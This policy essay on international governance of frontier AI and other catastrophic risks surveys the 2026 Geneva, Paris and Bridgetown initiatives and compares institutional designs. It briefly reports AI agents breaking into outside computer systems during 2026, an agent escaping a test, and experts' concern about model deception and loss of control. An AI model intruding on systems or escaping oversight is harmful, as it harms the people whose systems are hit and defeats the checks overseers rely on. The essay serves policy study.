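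The case is also strong for measures that produce evidence. A duty to report accidents is a small burden compared with a ban, and governments would learn earlier from the reports whether they need a ban. Governments could also agree in advance on which test results would make them act, as space agencies have done with the odds of an asteroid impact.

### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the panel's preliminary report as a common starting point. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The Dialogue can't make rules. A second will follow in New York in May 2027.

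By September the subject had become much more urgent, partly because AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer. On 21 September Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at the time. The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

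Twenty-two leaders initially signed the Call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and that the Call doesn't define the thresholds or create an agency. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

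Two days after the launch, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Bengio also spoke. China and the United States can each veto any rules the Council might impose. Many Council members said its work should not interfere with that of other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal.

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers. They produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), in which companies also made commitments. In the Dutch government's copy, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

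ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the promises. Governments, developers and researchers would create a common framework for testing models, building on the institutes' network. They would look especially for signs that a model could help with cyber attacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, or that people could lose control of a system. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public database. Developers would disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

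The first signatories were six governments, ten companies and four non-governmental organisations, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This is only his suggestion so far, but it would make the commitments much harder to ignore.

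Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the last of these meetings, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. They called on UN members to begin talks on a "multilateral AI risk management framework", and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants governments to develop it within a year. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice.

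Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. It wouldn't be a treaty, and the Bridgetown call isn't an agreement. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises Guterres's opening speech, in which he said he wanted governments to use the same terms and produce comparable assessments, so that one country could understand another's tests, but didn't want a single model for every country.

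The hosts also asked for money and computing power for poorer countries. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion to a fund for AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. Guterres's successor will have to decide how hard to press for the talks.

### Where the United States and China stand

| Initiative | Main request | Support | United States | China |
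|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Did not sign at the launch | Did not sign at the launch |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common tests, a public database of results and early warnings | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Treasury secretary attended, but the government did not sign | Did not sign |
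| Bridgetown call, 23 November | Talks on a risk management framework | Issued by the hosts, with no list of signatories | Planned to send a senior diplomat; no known commitment | Experts due to attend; no known commitment |

China, the United States and Britain all signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

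The American objection is mainly to international authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the 2026 meeting he said that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand. Guterres had used almost the same sentence in July to argue for the scientific panel. If Kratsios meant that governments need to understand AI first, that is a reason to support an international body that only assesses risks, but his government voted against the experts who would do that.

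China's absence from a call for a UN-backed institution is harder to explain, because China says it wants the UN to lead. It may prefer an institution it helped to design. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps with headquarters in Shanghai.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument in this tradition for a UN-centred system. Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. They wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and universities in China and Europe. They argue that no country can effectively restrain a technology that crosses borders, or escape its effects.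 They want a global system that treats safety and equal access to AI as parts of the same task, and they criticise export controls as a zero-sum policy that leaves less room for cooperation.

The emphasis on access appeals to governments that fear missing out on AI's benefits, and it also serves China's interest in ending American restrictions on chips. The Norwegian-Finnish Call and the Bridgetown hosts asked for wider access too. But the American government treats its lead in chips as a security matter and is unlikely to accept a safety system that requires it to give up that lead.

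### Whose voices and which harms?

A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, objects in the IPS Journal to how the Security Council heard the case. Besides the members' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. No women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society. Company heads warned of the dangers of a race in which they are competing. The Council also said little about unemployment, discrimination, young people's mental health or the growing wealth of a few firms.

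Company heads have a strong claim to be heard because they know things about their systems that no international body can find out for itself. But for the same reason, a government that learns about the danger mainly from developers can't easily tell whether a warning is sincere or is meant to advertise a powerful product or win rules that would burden smaller competitors.

Specialists partly support the complaint about neglected harms. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts thought 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, five risks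 stayed above 10%. Inequality and unemployment was one of them, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

Saeri and colleagues' survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so a job-market shock could qualify without killing anyone. The survey supports including unemployment in any assessment of AI, but it doesn't show that unemployment threatens humanity as a whole.

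The criticism also fits the Security Council much better than the UN panel, because the Council's job is peace and security, while the panel's seven areas already include the economy, human rights and children. A single institution that had to cover everything might do it badly, since a specialist in youth unemployment has little to contribute to a test for biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues found a further problem with all these harms. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for protecting them, so the people who could reduce the risk are not the ones most exposed to it.

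Some critics think the search for a new institution is a mistake. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, says politicians have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce their laws on AI and computer crime and threaten executives with prison. The Canadian legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau, in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, makes a similar complaint about the Paris Call. He doesn't object to its contents, but he doesn't think voluntary promises will work without regulators to follow up on them.

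Spielkamp is right that the countries with the most important AI companies don't need anyone's permission to regulate them, but Barbados can't regulate those companies. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, the Barbadian government would depend on American prosecutors, or on whatever conditions it had managed to attach to the agent's sale.

### What a host for AI risk work would need

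An organisation that took on this work would first need access to models before their release, because some harm can happen while a developer is still testing a system, as it did in the summer of 2026. Testers who can only type questions into a model may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. They learn more if the developer switches those safeguards off, and more still if they can examine the model's internal workings. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are worth stealing, so testers would probably have to work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. Few companies would want a rival state's citizens among the testers.

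The host would also need to hear about accidents and near misses. Zeng and colleagues report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Their figures come from an OECD database that relies on news reports, so the rise could reflect more press coverage rather than more harm, and anything a company has kept quiet is missing. Some official reporting has begun, but no worldwide body automatically receives the reports. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Californian law that took effect in January 2026 does the same, usually within 15 days.

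Interpreting the reports and running the tests takes experts. The UN panel's members do its work alongside other jobs, which leaves them enough time to review research but not to test models every month. Companies can also pay engineers far more than the UN can. The shortage of experts is worst in poor countries. Gill cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

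Finally, the host would have to work quickly, because a yearly report may describe models that companies have already replaced. Governments can create an institution fast when they want to. The IPS Journal article cites the International Energy Agency, which opened in 1974, about a year after an oil embargo began. But energy ministries already existed then, whereas few governments now have an AI ministry. The article adds that none of these AI ministries has the power to investigate or punish companies.

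### Atomic energy, CERN and aviation as models

Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is attractive because the agency has its own technical staff and a legal right to send them into nuclear plants. An AI agency with similar rights would have access that no existing body has.

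The five recognised nuclear powers accept nuclear inspections only voluntarily. A similar exemption would matter more for AI, because the United States and China build most frontier models. An AI agency that exempted them would inspect dozens of countries that can't build such a model, so it would need both powers' agreement from the start.

AI is also harder to measure than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because there is no comparable measure of a model's ability to deceive. Inspectors could instead count advanced chips, which come from a few factories, or measure the computing power used to train a model. But a threshold based on computing power would quickly go out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could build an equally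 capable model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

A joint laboratory modelled on CERN would avoid the problem of access by building its own models. The closest recent proposal, by Bengio and researchers at several European institutions, is a blueprint for multinational AI development. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) describes it as a plan to pool computing power, data and talent, partly to protect the participating countries' sovereignty and competitiveness. Such a laboratory could attract good scientists, study dangerous model behaviour openly and train testers from countries that have none.

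But CERN's whole budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. A laboratory with much less computing power than the leading companies would study older kinds of models. If governments paid for it to keep up, it might become another competitor in the race. Either way, it would learn nothing about a company's secret models or hidden accidents.

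Aviation has the best system for learning from accidents. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. Pilots and engineers can also report near misses confidentially. The UN's aviation agency audits governments, as the Thai case showed, but national regulators approve aircraft, and they can ground them within days. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, and most of the world followed before the United States did. The American regulator had relied heavily on Boeing's engineers when it approved the aircraft.

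This arrangement gives importing countries some power over a foreign manufacturer. Macron's proposal to make the Paris principles a condition of market access would do the same for AI, and so would Mottley's demand that Barbados be able to switch off any AI system it buys. Countries have less power over software, because people can reach a banned model over the internet or download a free copy. This power also applies only to products, so a regulator can't use it to keep out an agent that escapes from a test in another country before the company has anything to sell.

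| Need | Atomic energy model | CERN model | Aviation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Inspectors could examine them if the United States and China agreed | Full access to its own models, none to companies' | National regulators could test them before sale, but might miss models for internal use |
| Incident reports | States could have a duty to report | Only its own incidents | Shared investigations and confidential reports |
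| Technical staff | Its own inspectors | Its own researchers | Mostly in national regulators |
| Speed | Slow to set up, and thresholds go out of date | Slow and expensive to build | Quick to ban a product, slower to agree on standards |

Aviation's methods for reporting and investigation would be the easiest to copy soon, because Europe and California already require some AI companies to file reports. Regulators there could pass on what isn't secret, and the UN panel or the institutes' network could check the pooled reports for the same kind of failure at several companies. Aviation safety improved partly through the study of crashes that each killed a few hundred people. With AI, investigators would have to learn as much as they could from near misses, because the first full accident might be too large to learn from.

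## Should one global body, many bodies or clubs of states do the work?

A reporting system for AI accidents would not show governments how the danger from AI compares with that from a pandemic or a nuclear war, or make anyone responsible for identifying precautions, such as storing food, that help against several dangers at once. Governments could give this work to a new UN office, to existing specialised bodies with better coordination, to a club of willing states, or to strong national offices that share their assessments.

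### A central UN office

The best-known plan for a central office comes from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. An early version, its *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021), lists ten threats to human survival, from nuclear war and uncontrolled AI to a burst of gamma rays. That September, more than 200 people signed the project's *Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2021), including Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The signatories wanted the office to identify and monitor long-term threats to humanity and coordinate research on them, but they first asked only for a General Assembly resolution ordering a feasibility study.

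In a Millennium Project press release (2021), chief executive Jerome Glenn argued that the UN needs an office that works only on long-term concerns, because immediate crises always seem to overrule them. This is a good argument, since an official responsible for both a current flood and a possible supereruption will spend their time on the flood. The signatories were less convincing about money. They thought the UN could create the office without straining its budget by reallocating resources and working with universities, but some other department would have to give up those resources.

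Guterres responded by asking Glenn to meet the head of his planning unit. In the Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022), Glenn told the signatories that the main idea of their proposal was now in the Secretary-General's plans, which promised regular reports on global risk. This was optimistic, since the reports turned out to be opinion surveys and the UN still has no such office five years later.

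The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a study paid for by Finland's foreign ministry, considered a "UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction". Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors suggested that a small team could begin inside the UN's disaster office or its humanitarian office and separate once it was established. They also saw that a weak office might leave the world with less protection than before, because other agencies could decide that extreme risks were no longer their problem.

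Some governments would prefer a weak office. WFM-Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* notes that states which don't want strong oversight resist giving such an envoy much authority, so the post could become symbolic. A risk office needs less authority than an envoy who challenges policies, but it needs the right to publish without permission. A team inside another agency would find that right hard to defend, because its managers depend on the goodwill of governments that the team's findings might embarrass.

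Another suggestion is to give the task to the Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six principal organs. It supervised territories on their way to self-government and, as UNA-UK notes, suspended its work in 1994. Guterres proposed a new role for it in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda*. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* quotes his proposal for a forum that would act for future generations and advise on the global commons, which are shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere.

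The Trusteeship Council has some advantages over an ordinary office because it has the same formal status in the UN Charter as the Security Council and decides by simple majority, with no veto. It could also debate warnings that no body now has to answer. But under the current Charter its only members would be the Security Council's five permanent members. Changing its membership would require an amendment ratified by two-thirds of all UN members, including those five. No amendment has taken effect since 1973, and governments left the idea out of the Pact for the Future. They have also turned down more modest proposals. According to United Nations University, states at the 2012 Rio+20 summit could not agree on a UN guardian for future generations because of concerns about how to represent countries at different levels of development. Even if states revived the Trusteeship Council, its diplomats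 would need someone else to write the risk assessments.

### Existing bodies with better coordination

Most international work on catastrophic risk already takes place in what political scientists call regime complexes. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, with no hierarchy among them. When Rhodes and Kemp mapped these institutions in 2019, they found many rules for some hazards and hardly any for others:

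| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Treaties, funds and regular scientific assessments | No mechanism for a rapid response to a tipping point |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on weapons, testing and proliferation | Very little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Health regulations, disease networks and a weapons ban | No verification of the ban, and weak health systems in many countries |
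| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | A ban on hostile use and a non-binding moratorium | No binding rules for research or civilian use |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists and observatories | No organisation in charge, and no common alert levels |
| Highly capable AI | Voluntary principles and safety research | No international law |
| Unknown risks | Separate national foresight exercises | Nobody brings the results together |

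The best-governed hazards aren't always the most likely. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand, yet asteroids are much better governed. For example, contributors to a shared database on volcanic unrest can keep new data private for two years, whereas asteroid observers have a strong custom of sharing data openly.

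Supporters of using many bodies can point out that specialised bodies already have treaties, laboratories and expert staff. Trouble at one doesn't stop the others, and states can try different methods and copy what works. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) finds a similar argument in a book by Matthijs Maas on AI governance, but considers it optimistic at a time when international law may have less legitimacy than ever.

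Coordination works best between bodies with similar jobs. The UN's health and food agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health run a joint early warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people. Nobody runs an equivalent for famines caused by volcanic eruptions or nuclear war, although both could ruin harvests in the same way. Rhodes and Kemp recommend that the UN build up its capacity to look ahead and coordinate across hazards. That would probably mean creating a small central office, even if it were called something else.

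They also recommend exploring "tail risk treaties", particularly for environmental risks, under which states would rapidly step up their efforts when early warning signs of catastrophic change appeared. For example, members might have to cut emissions faster if the Atlantic currents weakened past a set point. The advantage is that governments could agree on the response before anyone knew who would suffer most from it, and a reluctant state couldn't stall by reopening the negotiations.

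Most warnings of a rare event are false. Suppose an ocean current begins to collapse in 2% of decades, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those decades and 5% of the others. In 1,000 decades there would be 18 genuine warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% would be genuine. Acting on every warning would still be worthwhile if the response cost less than 27% of the damage it would prevent in a real collapse. But voters who had paid for two false alarms might not accept a third. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring only extra monitoring after the first sign and expensive measures after several.

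A World Bank scheme shows that a trigger can also be too strict. During the West African Ebola epidemic, large international funds arrived only in October 2014, when there were ten times as many cases as in July. The bank responded in 2016 with a fund that included insurance worth up to $500 million, which would pay out automatically when an outbreak met set conditions. The Global Priorities Project welcomed it as a precedent for cooperation on larger risks. From 2018 to 2020 another Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the insurance paid nothing, because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, by which time the virus had reached almost every country. The World Bank closed the fund a year later.

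### Clubs of willing states

A club is a small group of states that agree on rules among themselves. IPS Journal's examples of clubs that move quickly include the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

The energy agency's 16 founding members agreed to hold emergency stocks, and to cut consumption and share oil if the group lost 7% of its supply. The agency's staff decide whether that has happened. If they find that it has, the measures go ahead unless a large majority of members votes to stop them. This is close to the trigger Rhodes and Kemp have in mind. One weakness showed during the Iranian revolution of 1979, when the group's shortage stayed below 7% and the sharing system did not start, even though oil prices more than doubled. Members have since relied mainly on more flexible joint releases from their stocks.

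The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force in July 1989, and by the following April it had issued 40 recommendations. It has no treaty. Members examine one another's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries with suspicion. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, although it has only about 40 members.

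The same success leads to the strongest objection to clubs, which is that they can harm people who have little say in the rules. In 2000 the task force named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of which was a member at the time. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of its GDP after the task force put it on its "grey list". AI governance could develop in the same way. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries belonged to none.

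A club can reduce this problem by opening its membership and giving outsiders a say before it penalises them, though this makes it slower. Good voting rules can recover some of the speed. According to the IPS Journal article, members of the OECD's convention on bribery approve reports on one another by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block the report on itself. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, has a different advantage, according to the same article. Its members are officials with roughly the same job in each country, so they can carry out at home what they agree abroad.

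Clubs for catastrophic risk would have less to offer outsiders. A country that ignores the task force may lose access to foreign banks, but a nuclear-armed state that ignored a club on nuclear risk might lose very little. Clubs are also vulnerable when a powerful member leaves. Over 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in January 2025. Many countries kept the tax, but a year later they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

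### National offices that exchange assessments

In the last design, each government would create its own office, which would require no new international authority. The office would have a legal right to see intelligence and company data, a duty to count harm abroad, and permission to share its findings. Each government could pay for its office from its own budget, and no other country could veto the work. Rhodes and Kemp want a way to pool national foresight exercises so that analysts can compare them across countries and over time.

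This design is probably the best at reaching secret information, because states can compel companies and trust their own spies. But that information may not reach other countries. Chesterman notes that in 2026 the American government began to examine powerful AI models before their release, under a voluntary scheme with classified tests. Other countries may be safer because of these tests, but they can't check the results or use them in their own assessments. Rhodes and Kemp couldn't assess how far intelligence agencies already share what they know about emerging risks, although they thought this sharing might be a vital part of the system.

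Exchanges also become cumbersome as more countries join. Twenty offices would need 190 arrangements to deal with one another directly, but only 20 to work through a shared secretariat. The secretariat could translate different scales into common terms, which would help with the mismatch between, say, the British and Swiss assessments of volcanoes. It would need funding to supply assessments for countries too poor to produce their own.

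### The four designs compared

| Test | Central UN office | Coordinated existing bodies | Club | National offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | All hazards, if the Assembly agrees | Clear for some hazards, absent for others | Whatever the members choose | Set by national law, usually for one country |
| Independence | Weak if staff need clearance to publish | Strong for ozone scientists, weaker for climate summaries | Depends on the largest members | Depends on each government |
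| Secret and company data | Only what others hand over | Good for declared nuclear material, poor for AI and biology | Good among members that trust one another | Best at home, poor abroad |
| Speed | Slow to create, quick to warn | Already running, slow to fill gaps | Quick | Quick at home, uneven abroad |
| Legitimacy | Highest, since every state has a vote | High where nearly every state belongs | Low among outsiders | High at home, low abroad |
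| Money | Needs little, from an organisation in debt | Many budgets, several of them shrinking | Members can afford it | Secure in rich countries only |
| If a great power leaves | Keeps its mandate, loses money and data | Damage limited to the bodies it leaves | May collapse or change its rules | Others carry on without its data |

None of the designs combines wide legitimacy with good access to secrets. This matters less for volcanoes, asteroids, climate change and the effects of nuclear war, because most of the evidence on them is public and a central office could assess them well with about a dozen staff and a library. For engineered pathogens and AI, the most important facts are inside laboratories and companies, and an office that relied on published research would usually learn them late. National offices could give a UN office some of those facts, but only in the form their governments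 approved.

The designs can also support one another. A club could test a method of assessment and later offer it to everyone, and a UN office could compare national findings even if it had no right to inspect anything. Merging them into one body would lose the main benefit of having several, which is that one government's departure or one agency's mistake doesn't affect them all.

### A warning from a laboratory

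Suppose a university laboratory in a middle-income country modifies a flu virus while working on a vaccine. On Monday its scientists find that the new strain spreads through the air between animals and that existing vaccines don't protect against it. On Tuesday a technician develops a fever. Someone now has to isolate the technician's contacts, warn any country they have visited, start work on a vaccine and find out whether other laboratories are doing similar experiments.

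In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details, the Dutch government required an export licence for one of the papers, and the WHO held a meeting. Both papers appeared in full in 2012. Nobody caught the virus, but the response depended on which governments and journals happened to be involved.

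In all four designs, the laboratory and its own government learn first, and only that government can seal the building or quarantine people. The designs differ in what happens next.

A central UN office would hear about the virus only if the government, the university or a worried scientist told it. Its staff could then alert the WHO and ask other countries about similar experiments, which is not clearly any existing agency's job. If the government denied the report, the warning would stall, and the office would have to decide whether to publish an unconfirmed claim that could ground the country's flights. Publishing too much detail might also help someone copy the experiment.

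Existing bodies would have clearer powers but might not know which of them should act. States must tell the WHO about unusual public health events whatever their origin, but while nobody is ill, officials could argue that there is nothing to report. Once people fell ill, the WHO would take the lead. The animal health organisation might also have a role, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate if a state alleges that somebody used the virus as a weapon. Agencies could lose days establishing whether they were dealing with an accident, an attack or a natural outbreak. A tail risk treaty could save some of that time. For example, it could oblige every member to share samples and suspend similar experiments after one confirmed infection with a laboratory-made strain. But the country concerned would have to confirm the infection, and it might delay testing.

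A club of states would work very well if the country where an outbreak began were a member. Members could hear of it within hours, divide up the vaccine research and pause risky experiments in their own laboratories. If the country were outside the club, members might learn of the outbreak only through intelligence and hesitate to reveal how they knew. Non-members could also suffer if the club kept the news to itself. If infections doubled every five days and a neighbouring country heard 15 days after the members did, there would already be eight times as many infections.

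A strong national office might discover the problem first, because it could already have the right to inspect the laboratory. It would probably tell its allies the same day but might not tell a rival, especially if the laboratory also did secret work on defence against biological weapons. The Global Priorities Project says that joint planning for engineered pandemics could expose what each country is able to do, so thorough planning may be possible only between states with deep strategic trust. It suggests starting with the European Union or with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Countries outside such groups might not learn about the virus until it was reported publicly.

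One global body, many bodies and clubs of states would all be held up if the first government to know about an accident was determined to hide it. Better protection for scientists who report accidents would help under any of these arrangements, and so would compensation for countries that lose trade because they reported one. These measures could make more difference than the choice of institution.

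Governments could also hold international exercises for outbreaks of pathogens with new properties, as the Global Priorities Project recommended in 2017. It found that most exercises dealt with natural outbreaks, and that those on deliberate attacks usually involved known diseases such as smallpox and plague. A core group of states could run these international exercises and report to the formal bodies without waiting for a treaty amendment. Exercises can lead to action. In 2002 the American government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise on the disease had gone badly.

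### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second, and he traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that states can sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But he reports that at the UN's 2024 summit, governments did not want to create an ambitious institution for AI, let alone fund one.

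The Global Priorities Project accepts much of this history. It found that international action often depends on a traumatic event that many countries share, and that even small changes take years without one. For instance, a ban on blinding laser weapons took effect 12 years after a government first raised the subject. But the Project argues that an event terrible enough to prove the urgency of existential risk "might well come too late".

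The danger of waiting for a crisis before acting depends on whether smaller disasters are likely to come first. If, for some hazard, disasters that shock the world but leave it able to respond are nine times as common as those it can't recover from, there is a 10% chance that the first disaster is unrecoverable. For natural pandemics the chance is probably much lower, because moderate outbreaks are common. Nobody knows the ratio for nuclear war or a very capable AI system, so waiting for a crisis means accepting an unknown chance that the first one is unrecoverable.

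Chesterman's claim is also much stronger for bodies with authority than for those that only assess. States created the climate panel, the panel on nuclear war and the UN's AI panel without a catastrophe prompting them. A crisis does not guarantee reform either. Even after COVID-19, governments did not give Guterres standing authority to convene an emergency platform.

People who want to create a global body can make better use of a crisis if they already have a plan. Diplomats from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the outline of the UN during the war, at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. Fifty countries signed the Charter seven weeks after Germany surrendered. Drafting the rules of a global risk office now, including its right to publish and its access to national data, would cost very little.
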